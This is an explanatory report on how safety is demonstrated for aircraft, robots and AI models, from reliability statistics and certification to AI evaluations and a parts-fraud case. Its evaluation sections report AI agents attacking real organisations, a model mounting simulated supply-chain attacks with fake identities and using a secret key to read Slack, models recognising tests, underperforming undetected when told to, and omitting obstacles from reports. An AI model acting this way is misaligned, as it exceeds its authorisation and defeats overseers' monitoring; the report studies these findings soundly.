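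Some engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating from the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this kind to data from an earlier programming experiment. For one program, the model predicted that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so hours logged before the repair do not fully count towards the repaired version.

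They also found that if a tester starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of doing so for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester needs either a billion failure-free hours of testing or strong grounds for confidence beforehand.

Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the required testing would take 16 days. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, and so would a walking robot. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible. Confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on whatever decides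 that a result is correct. For a household robot, the simulator would have to reproduce wet floors, loose rugs and the behaviour of toddlers.

### How aviation meets a target it cannot test

The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. Engineers then work out what would happen if each component failed. They also start from each possible disaster and trace back the combinations of failures that could cause it. This second method, called fault tree analysis, lets them calculate the tiny probability of a disaster from larger probabilities that they can measure.

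A control system can have two channels, either of which can do the job. If each channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours, a test of a thousand units could demonstrate that rate in under two weeks. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or 10^-10, which is a tenth of the target.

Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a common power supply. Shared failures then occur at a rate of 0.01 × 10^-5, or 10^-7 per hour, which is a thousand times the first estimate and a hundred times the limit. The design meets the target only if no more than about one failure in 10,000 is shared, and adding a third channel on the same power supply would not help. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes. The FAA's list includes leaking fluids, small fires,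 design errors and sensors that supply several systems. The original 737 MAX was certified even though one faulty sensor could make its software push the nose down.

Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. For serious hidden failures that designers cannot eliminate, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault could go undetected is no more than one in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. A robot's emergency-stop circuit has the same problem, since nobody may discover it is broken until they press the button.

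Redundancy works much less well for software. Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake, so engineers have tried having separate teams write different versions. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* that separate versions still bring some improvement over a single one.

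It is very hard to measure how much a second version improves safety. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers might then assume the versions fail independently and credit the pair with a failure rate of 10^-10 per hour, when the true rate is 10^-7. The same difficulty arises when one AI model checks another's answers for safety, particularly if the two have similar training data.

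Aviation therefore relies on controlling how software is developed. The usual standard is DO-178C, which an industry committee published in 2011 and the FAA accepts. It sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect of a failure. At the top level, developers must meet 71 objectives. They must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement. When a decision in the program depends on several conditions, their tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For many of the objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

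DO-178C does not produce a failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the one-in-a-billion limit excludes software faults. They objected that regulators using the standard's predecessor, DO-178B, asked for an extremely low probability of failure and then accepted a method that could not establish it. Some defenders of the standard used the same argument to conclude that, because nobody can demonstrate the rate, it must be right to certify software without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that the industry had collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. Other industries have the same gap. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability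 this way.

The best defence of aviation's method is that aircraft designed with this mixture of calculation and judgement have proved acceptably safe in service, which is why the FAA has kept the Concorde numbers. That is a good argument for airliners, which have flown for decades and whose designs usually change in small steps, but humanoid robots and frontier models have no comparable record. DO-178C also relies on people having specified what each part of the program should do, which they have not done for software that learns its behaviour from data.

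### One million household robots

Suppose a million robots each work 2,000 hours a year, about the same as a full-time job, and the regulator wants them to kill fewer than one person a year. The fleet works 2 billion hours a year, so the death rate must be below one per 2 billion hours. By the rule of three, the maker would need 6 billion hours without a death, or three years of work by the entire fleet. A test fleet of 1,000 robots running nonstop would need 685 years.

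The testing required equals three years of work by the whole fleet, whatever its size, because a larger fleet needs a lower death rate per hour to stay below one death a year. A test on a small number of machines before sale therefore cannot support a promise to stay below that limit.

The regulator might consider a limit of one death a year too strict. In 2023, about 3.5 of every 100,000 full-time American workers died from injuries at work, or 35 per million. If the robots were allowed to cause 35 deaths a year, the test would shrink to about 170 million hours, which would still take 1,000 machines nearly 20 years. The worker death rate is a lenient standard for robots, since the people they killed would mostly be bystanders who had not accepted the risk by taking a job.

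Lesser harms are much easier to test for. If the limit were 1,000 serious injuries a year across the fleet, a 250-day test of 1,000 robots could show compliance, provided they injured nobody. A sensible regulator would ask for direct test evidence for injuries, and fault analysis and redundancy for deaths.

Robots are in some ways easier to make fail-safe than aircraft, because a wheeled machine can usually stop when something goes wrong, while an aeroplane has to keep flying. But a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, so it needs enough working parts to sit down first. All these calculations use averages over many separate failures, so they do not cover the hostile update that Vermeer and colleagues fear, which might cause a fleet to kill many people at once after years without a death.

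### What self-driving cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

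If the cars did cause deaths and the aim was to estimate their death rate to within 20%, the figure would rise to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could reveal a good deal about the risk of injury, at least if the cars performed perfectly. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever methods they used.

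Companies launched driverless services before their cars had driven 275 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened one to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Compared with its estimate for human drivers in the same cities, they had about 80% fewer crashes that injured anyone and about 90% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

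Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. But Waymo made the comparison itself, using estimates of how many crashes human drivers fail to report, and this might explain part of the difference. Waymo also changed its software repeatedly, so the miles were driven by many versions of it.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, with a 25% chance of none, so even zero deaths over that distance would not have shown that Waymo's death rate was lower. A fair comparison also has to count deaths in robotaxi crashes regardless of fault, as the national rate does for all crashes. That includes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and one person died.

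A low injury rate can also hide a serious fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. An aviation-style fault analysis would have ranked this defect among the most serious whether or not anyone was hurt, so a regulator needs fault analysis as well as injury rates.

The robotaxi record is a reasonable argument for staged release, in which a product gets more freedom as its record grows. Aviation has done this with twin-engined airliners. US rules generally kept them within an hour's flight of an airport until 1985, when the FAA began allowing two hours for aircraft with reliable enough engines. It extended the limit to three hours in 1988. Littlewood and Strigini would accept a looser target early in a system's life, but only if the authorities openly treat it as a political decision about acceptable risk. Most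 of the people on the road during the early stages have not agreed to be part of the experiment.

### AI queries and deliberate misuse

A chatbot's failure rate is most naturally measured per query. Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day and its developer wants fewer than one answer a day to recommend a fatal dose of medicine. The failure rate must be below 10^-9 per query, and by the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion test queries without a failure. Unlike the required hours of robot testing, this is feasible, because a developer can run huge numbers of queries in parallel.

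Judging 3 billion answers at a minute each would take 25,000 people a year of full-time work, so in practice another program would do most of it. If that program consistently missed one kind of dangerous answer, 3 billion apparently clean results would not show whether the system gives such answers.

The calculation also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of what users will ask. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from tests requires this, and that results from one environment do not carry over to another. A developer can approximate this fairly well for ordinary users by sampling past conversations, although people find new uses for each new model.

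The assumption fails completely when someone is trying to misuse the model. Even if only one ordinary query in a billion would produce usable instructions for a weapon, someone who wants those instructions will rephrase the request after each refusal, perhaps with another model suggesting variations, and may publish the wording that works. The attack could then succeed nearly every time for anyone who copies it, while the failure rate across all queries hardly changes.

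The FAA applies its numerical safety targets only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", so they don't cover deliberate misuse. Airlines deal with hijackers through passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors instead. Safe ratings are a better precedent for AI misuse. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates some safes by how long they resist skilled attackers with specified tools, and a TL-30 safe must hold out for 30 minutes of working time. A target for misuse of an AI model could similarly require that a team with a stated level of skill, access and computing power fail to get the prohibited help within a stated number of hours. The result would hold only for the methods the team knew, so the developer would have to repeat the test whenever someone found a better attack.

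## Testing AI models and robots before release

Nobody can run enough random trials to show that a frontier model or a household robot almost never causes a disaster, so evaluators build situations in which particular dangers would probably show up if present. Such testing of AI models is only a few years old and mostly voluntary. Industrial robots have had safety standards for decades, but these suit an arm bolted to a factory floor much better than a machine that walks around a kitchen.

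### How evaluators test models

Most testing of frontier models concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. Cyber tests are the most realistic, since a simulated network can closely resemble a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

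AISI announced on 1 December that two AI models had cracked its hardened cyber range, a test network. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had automated protection but no staff defending it, and a faulty router setting gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

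Biological tests are less direct because evaluators cannot ask a novice to make a pathogen. They use substitutes such as exam questions, laboratory troubleshooting and expert review of the model's advice. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported from AISI's work that by December 2025 some models were outscoring PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests in biology and chemistry. Those scores do not show that a model could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

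The substitutes can also give conflicting results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi reviewed the biological results OpenAI published for its November model. Some of OpenAI's own scores were slightly lower than those for GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found both gains and losses. A regulator whose rule depended on biological capability would have to decide which of these results to use.

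Tests for loss of control measure what a model does when it has a chance to exceed its instructions. Some include a decoy, such as a poorly protected server that the model has no permission to touch. Others replay real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment with 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff, in which Astra took over for the final step and another model simulated the results of its actions. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

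To test whether models can automate research, OpenAI gives them tasks from its own laboratory. They have to work out why an experiment failed, write faster code for a chip, or train a small language model in less time. The tasks are convenient because they have clear scores, but much of a researcher's work is choosing what to try next. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first of OpenAI's publicly released models that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement.

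Developers decide how much access and time outside evaluators get. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time. AISI had access to Astra's full reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works under a voluntary agreement, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Reviews under Executive Order 14409 are voluntary too, so no US federal law guarantees an evaluator enough time to finish.

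### The GPT-6 Astra test

An accident in July led to AISI's best-documented test of 2026. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the classifiers, separate programs that block harmful cyber activity. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the others involved another company's models.

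AISI then built a test of whether newer models would do the same, this time with no real network within reach. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The model's task is to break into a named computer on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string of text. In most scenarios it starts with a summary of many hours of failed attempts. Internet access appears to be on by accident. The test checks whether the model will attempt a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target uses, even though outsiders maintain that software and nobody has authorised an attack on them.

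Another AI model wrote 100 scenarios. The researchers picked the ten that had most often provoked attacks in early trials and used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 simulated everything else, generating the output of every command and the replies of the software's maintainers. When Astra detected a mistake in the simulation, Opus 5 could go back and correct it. AI judges graded the transcripts, and people checked some of the grades. Astra's cyber classifiers were off throughout.

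Astra reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Astra sometimes created fake identities or made helpful contributions first to win a maintainer's trust. Many runs ended while it was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

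The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." In the ten most provocative scenarios, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is a large improvement, but the remaining rate is about 8%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, which neither older model ever did. It received an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A human operator who answered the question might have prevented many of these attacks, but companies often use agents so that nobody has to watch them.

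The 29.2% figure comes from scenarios that reproduced the conditions of a known accident, with a very hard task and an apparent way out. It does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, and OpenAI's product safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Astra may also have attacked more readily because it suspected a simulation. It sometimes gave this as a reason, and sometimes pointed out genuine errors in the simulated world. But it also invented errors, in one case claiming that a 64-character code was one character short and must therefore be fake. In some runs it attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real.

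The rate depends on how evaluators build the test. An earlier, less realistic version in OpenAI's system card produced the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two versions differed in several ways, so the increase can't be attributed to realism alone. Still, under a legal limit of, say, 20%, Astra would have passed the earlier version and failed the later one. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, though Souly and colleagues caution that Astra's greater suspicion of simulations may explain part of the gap.

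AISI published the later results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. An approval regime would have required OpenAI to wait for those results, or at least to explain the first version's 12% result before launch.

### From a test result to a safety finding

A model may fail to do something dangerous in a test only because the evaluator did not try hard enough. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as the models' minimum capabilities, since better software tools or a larger budget could improve the results. AISI has shown separately that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months when AISI announced that the model could break into Zero Energy. OpenAI had already recognised the general danger by then. *path to astra* explains that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for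 cybersecurity after it broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer without solving the problem gets credit for a skill it may not have, so evaluators have to read transcripts as well as count successes.

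A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in about 13% of its alignment tests, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers tried suppressing the internal patterns associated with this awareness, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

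The figures for newer models are higher, though rates vary widely between tests. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, which looks more like ordinary work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most recently, in November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

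A model that recognizes a test can bias the result in either direction. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better when it suspected a test, which would make it look safer than it is. Astra may have attacked more when it thought its targets were fake, which would make it look more dangerous. Evaluators therefore can't correct for this awareness by adding a fixed margin. OpenAI partly addressed the problem in its replayed tasks by discarding the runs in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test. In the remaining runs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol.

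That remedy detects awareness only when the model writes it down, and written reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this uninstructed, but a low score on a dangerous task is now weaker evidence of inability than it was a year ago.

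Evaluators also have to choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them off shows what the model can and will do without them, which matters if someone steals the weights or bypasses the safeguards, while testing with them on shows what a customer would get. A regulator needs both results, the first to decide how strong the safeguards must be and the second to check whether they work. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time its experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours.

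Aircraft tests also miss some problems, but an aircraft does not fly differently because it is being tested. An AI model may behave differently under test, so evaluators need evidence from ordinary use to check their results, and some of that evidence can only come after release.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its Astra results, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had improved in some ways, including showing less "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses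 GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that in tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

The decision is good evidence that pre-release tests can stop a product, even when the company has a launch date and strong competitors. This kind of fault is also fairly easy to find, since a model that oversteps its instructions often enough will do so during testing. Persistence and obedience may conflict here, because training a model not to give up can also make it less willing to stop at a boundary.

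The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence that voluntary testing is enough. OpenAI has not said what score would have counted as a pass, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra would have met the same standard. The company released GPT-6 Astra after AISI's first test had found simulated attacks in 12% of runs. It argued that the model was better aligned overall than its predecessor and that its safeguards covered the remaining risks.

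Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation. OpenAI said that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, though it may be much milder. In aviation, the FAA and the manufacturer would have agreed on the requirement and the test in advance, and there would be a documented answer on how the two faults compare.

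### What robot standards measure

Robots are easier to test in one respect, because evaluators can measure force with an instrument. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Its first part covers the robot as sold. The second covers the finished installation, including the tool on the end of the arm and the work it does, because an otherwise safe arm can become dangerous when fitted with a knife.

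Most industrial robots are safe because a fence keeps people away from them or sensors stop them when somebody approaches. Where people and robots may touch, the standard uses limits on force and pressure that ISO first published in 2016 as the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The pressure limits draw on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. If a robot traps part of the body, the force may not exceed 140 newtons on the hand or chest, or 65 newtons on the face. A brief impact may be twice as strong, except on the head.

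ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit by treating a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The peak force is F = v√(μk), where v is the approach speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) combines the two masses, m₁ and m₂. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kilograms.

Suppose a 35-kilogram humanoid walks into someone's chest. The combined mass μ is about 18.7 kilograms, so the robot could move at no more than 0.41 metres a second and stay within the 280-newton limit for a brief impact. At 2 metres a second, a very brisk walk, the peak force would be nearly 1,400 newtons, about five times the limit. Padding and flexible joints would reduce the force, which the tester would measure by driving the robot into a sensor with a spring as stiff as a human chest. To meet these limits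 everywhere, a humanoid would still have to move very slowly near people or detect them reliably. The limits are also based on healthy adults, so they may not protect the toddlers a household robot will meet.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers robots that help or carry people outside factories. It deals with hazards such as batteries, sharp edges, tipping over and collisions, but sets few numerical limits and leaves much more to the manufacturer's risk assessment. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots in general.

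Neither standard was written for two-legged machines. The usual last resort for a dangerous machine is an emergency stop that cuts the power, either at once or after a controlled halt. Cutting the power to a humanoid could make it fall on someone nearby. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. It will have to define a safe stop for a machine that needs power to stay upright, and a way to test falls. Until ISO finishes it, manufacturers that follow the existing standards closely will still have no agreed test for falls, one of the most obvious ways a humanoid could hurt someone.

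### What the EU will require from 2027

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, makes safety requirements compulsory for machines sold in the EU, including most robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction to the text moved the date from 14 January. The European Commission proposed amendments in May 2025, mainly to replace paper documents with digital ones. Because the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, robot makers will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation first.

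A manufacturer must assess the risks, design the machine to reduce them and keep a technical file that shows how it did so. Where people and robots share a space, the assessment must cover psychological stress as well as injury. A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine from a distance. The control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks, and the machine must record changes to its safety software.

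Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves. The main exception for AI is self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function, which needs an outside assessment. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, as most do. The requirement may also miss the software most likely to behave unexpectedly, because a manufacturer can use a learned system to control the legs and hands and a simple conventional circuit to handle emergency stops. This separation is often good engineering, but the learned system then arguably performs no safety function, even though it controls where the robot puts its feet.

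### Why safety tests have to include security

Unitree, a Chinese company, is one of the largest makers of legged robots. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several of its models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within wireless range could take complete control of a robot, which could then spread the attack to others nearby. Earlier that year the two had reported an undocumented remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a security company, found that a G1 was sending data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. Later in September, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

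A contact-force test measures a robot running the manufacturer's software. If the limits on speed and force are settings in that software, an intruder who controls the robot can change them, and the test result no longer applies. A robot that passed every collision test in ISO 10218 could then become dangerous without any change to its hardware. The 2025 edition of the standard calls for manufacturers to consider cyberattacks that could affect safety, which the previous edition did not.

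A combined test would give security specialists control of the robot's main computer and see whether they could make it exceed its force limits. If a separate circuit enforces those limits, the robot should still pass. Testers would also need to check how the robot accepts updates and whether one robot can infect another, which could turn an accident in one home into a problem for a whole fleet. The Unitree findings make the mass hijacking feared by Vermeer and colleagues more plausible, though the researchers who demonstrated the flaw did not report an attack on a fleet.

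### Learned software in aircraft

Many humanoids walk using neural networks trained in simulation. Aviation does not yet have a method for approving such software that regulators could borrow. Its usual software standard, DO-178C, relies on tracing requirements to code. In a network that recognises runways from a camera image, the behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and no particular group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a wet runway at dusk". The standard also requires tests of every decision in the program. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a small set of images could satisfy that rule without showing whether the network can find a runway.

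Engineers can sometimes prove that a small neural network will never make certain mistakes. In the 2017 paper *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The system consisted of 45 networks, each with only 300 internal units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Their program proved that some networks would never give certain kinds of bad advice, and it found a situation in which one network did. This works because people can write the requirement in terms of distances, speeds and angles, whereas nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels are a runway.

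The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards a substitute. Its guidance asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test on separate data, and check that the installed version behaves like the one they tested. The data thus partly replace the written requirements used in DO-178C. In November 2025 EASA published detailed proposals based on this approach and took public comments until February 2026. The proposals cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later.

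The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The agency plans to start with the first kind, in uses where a failure would do little harm. It has no general rule for certifying learned software and deals with applications individually. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been drafting a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which regulators could accept much as they accept DO-178C. The standard was still unfinished when EASA published its proposals.

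All three efforts focus on networks that are fixed before installation and do one defined job. EASA's 2024 guidance also left out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method many developers use to teach humanoids to walk.

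## Certifying hardware parts

A regulator that cannot fully test a finished machine can still control its parts. Aviation regulators require evidence about each part's design, maker and history, but a one-man British company sold parts with forged evidence for more than four years. Robot makers already use some certified safety parts. For AI, the chip matters most, and proposals range from chips whose location can be verified to chips that run only code with a mathematical proof of safety.

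### How an aircraft part becomes legal to install

A new aircraft part generally has to match an FAA-approved design and come from a maker with an FAA-approved quality system. Many parts come from the aircraft or engine manufacturer, whose production certificate covers them. Another company that wants to sell a replacement, such as a cheaper fuel pump, needs a parts manufacturer approval (PMA), which covers both the part's design and its production for use on named aircraft or engine models. The applicant must show that its design is identical to the approved one, or use tests and calculations to show that the part meets the airworthiness requirements.

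Technical standard orders set minimum performance standards for equipment that many kinds of aircraft use, such as seats, life vests and radios. A company authorised under one of these orders may make the equipment and mark it as compliant, but installing it needs separate approval because compliant equipment may not suit a particular aircraft. For example, a seat can pass its crash test but put more load on an aircraft's floor than the floor can take. Standard items such as bolts only have to meet a published specification.

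A release document then accompanies the part from seller to buyer. The American version is FAA Form 8130-3, and the European one is EASA Form 1. It identifies the part or batch, gives its condition (such as new, repaired or overhauled) and carries an authorised signature. For a new part, the signature certifies that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. For a used part, it certifies that an approved organisation did the listed work properly. Owners must retire some parts, such as turbine discs, after a fixed number of flights, so they also record how many flights each of these parts has made. The mechanic fitting the part must still check that it is undamaged and suits the aircraft.

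These rules apply to companies that make, repair and install parts, but much less to those that trade them. Neither the FAA nor its British counterpart requires a company that only buys and resells parts to hold an approval.

### The AOG Technics fraud

AOG Technics was such a trader, run by its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, from a home office in Surrey. Between January 2019 and July 2023 it sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates, for £6.9 million, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine.

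Zamora altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also forged shipping records to make it look as if he had bought the parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran, the French company that makes the CFM56 with GE. He signed documents and emailed customers under the names of invented sales and quality managers. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* adds that the certificates falsely described parts as new or overhauled, and that he sold many of the parts in bulk. His customers included airlines, repair shops and other parts suppliers, so some parts were probably resold before installation.

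The case emerged in June 2023, according to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*. Engineers at the Portuguese airline TAP doubted a part, and the airline asked Safran whether the part's certificate was authentic. Safran said it was fake. British, American and European regulators then issued alerts about everything AOG had sold, and airlines grounded planes while they searched for the parts.

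By October 2023 the engine's makers had traced suspect parts to more than 100 engines. When it announced the sentence, the Serious Fraud Office put the losses to airlines and manufacturers, including American Airlines and Ethiopian Airlines, at more than £39.3 million, almost six times what customers had paid for the parts.

British investigators worked with Portuguese authorities, and the Serious Fraud Office charged Zamora in 2025. He pleaded guilty on 1 December to fraudulent trading, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *Director Pleads Guilty to Fraud Over Fake Plane Parts Sales* (2025). In February 2026 a judge at Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to four years and eight months.

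No regulator has linked an accident to the parts, and some may have been serviceable. But without a reliable history nobody could tell which, so airlines had to treat them all as unfit to fly. The system had relied on documents that few buyers checked with the supposed issuer, and a single enquiry exposed the fraud. The parts cost about £115 each on average, which may explain why so few customers checked.

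Digital signatures would make that check nearly free. The manufacturer would sign each certificate with a secret cryptographic key, and the buyer's computer would verify the signature automatically. This would stop a forger from altering a certificate, but not from attaching a genuine one to the wrong part. Serial numbers help prevent such swaps for expensive components, but bolts sold by the bag don't have them.

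### Safety ratings for robot parts

Several robot parts deserve similar attention. Actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, determine how hard and how fast a robot can hit someone. Force sensors detect contact, and brakes hold the joints when the power fails. A safety controller is a separate computer that monitors measurements such as speed and cuts the power if they exceed a limit, regardless of the main computer's commands. The main onboard computer usually runs the learned software that chooses the robot's actions.

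Manufacturers can already buy controllers, brakes and sensors with functional-safety ratings, which cover protective systems that must work when needed. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). The machinery standard, ISO 13849, has five performance levels (PL a to PL e). Both set limits on dangerous failures, which leave the protection unable to act. The table applies these limits to the earlier example of a million household robots working a combined 2 billion hours a year. The SIL figures are for protection that operates often or continuously.

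| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Failures a year across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 to 10^-4 | PL a | No level | 20,000 to 200,000 |
| 3 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 | PL b | SIL 1 | 6,000 to 20,000 |
| 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-6 | PL c | SIL 1 | 2,000 to 6,000 |
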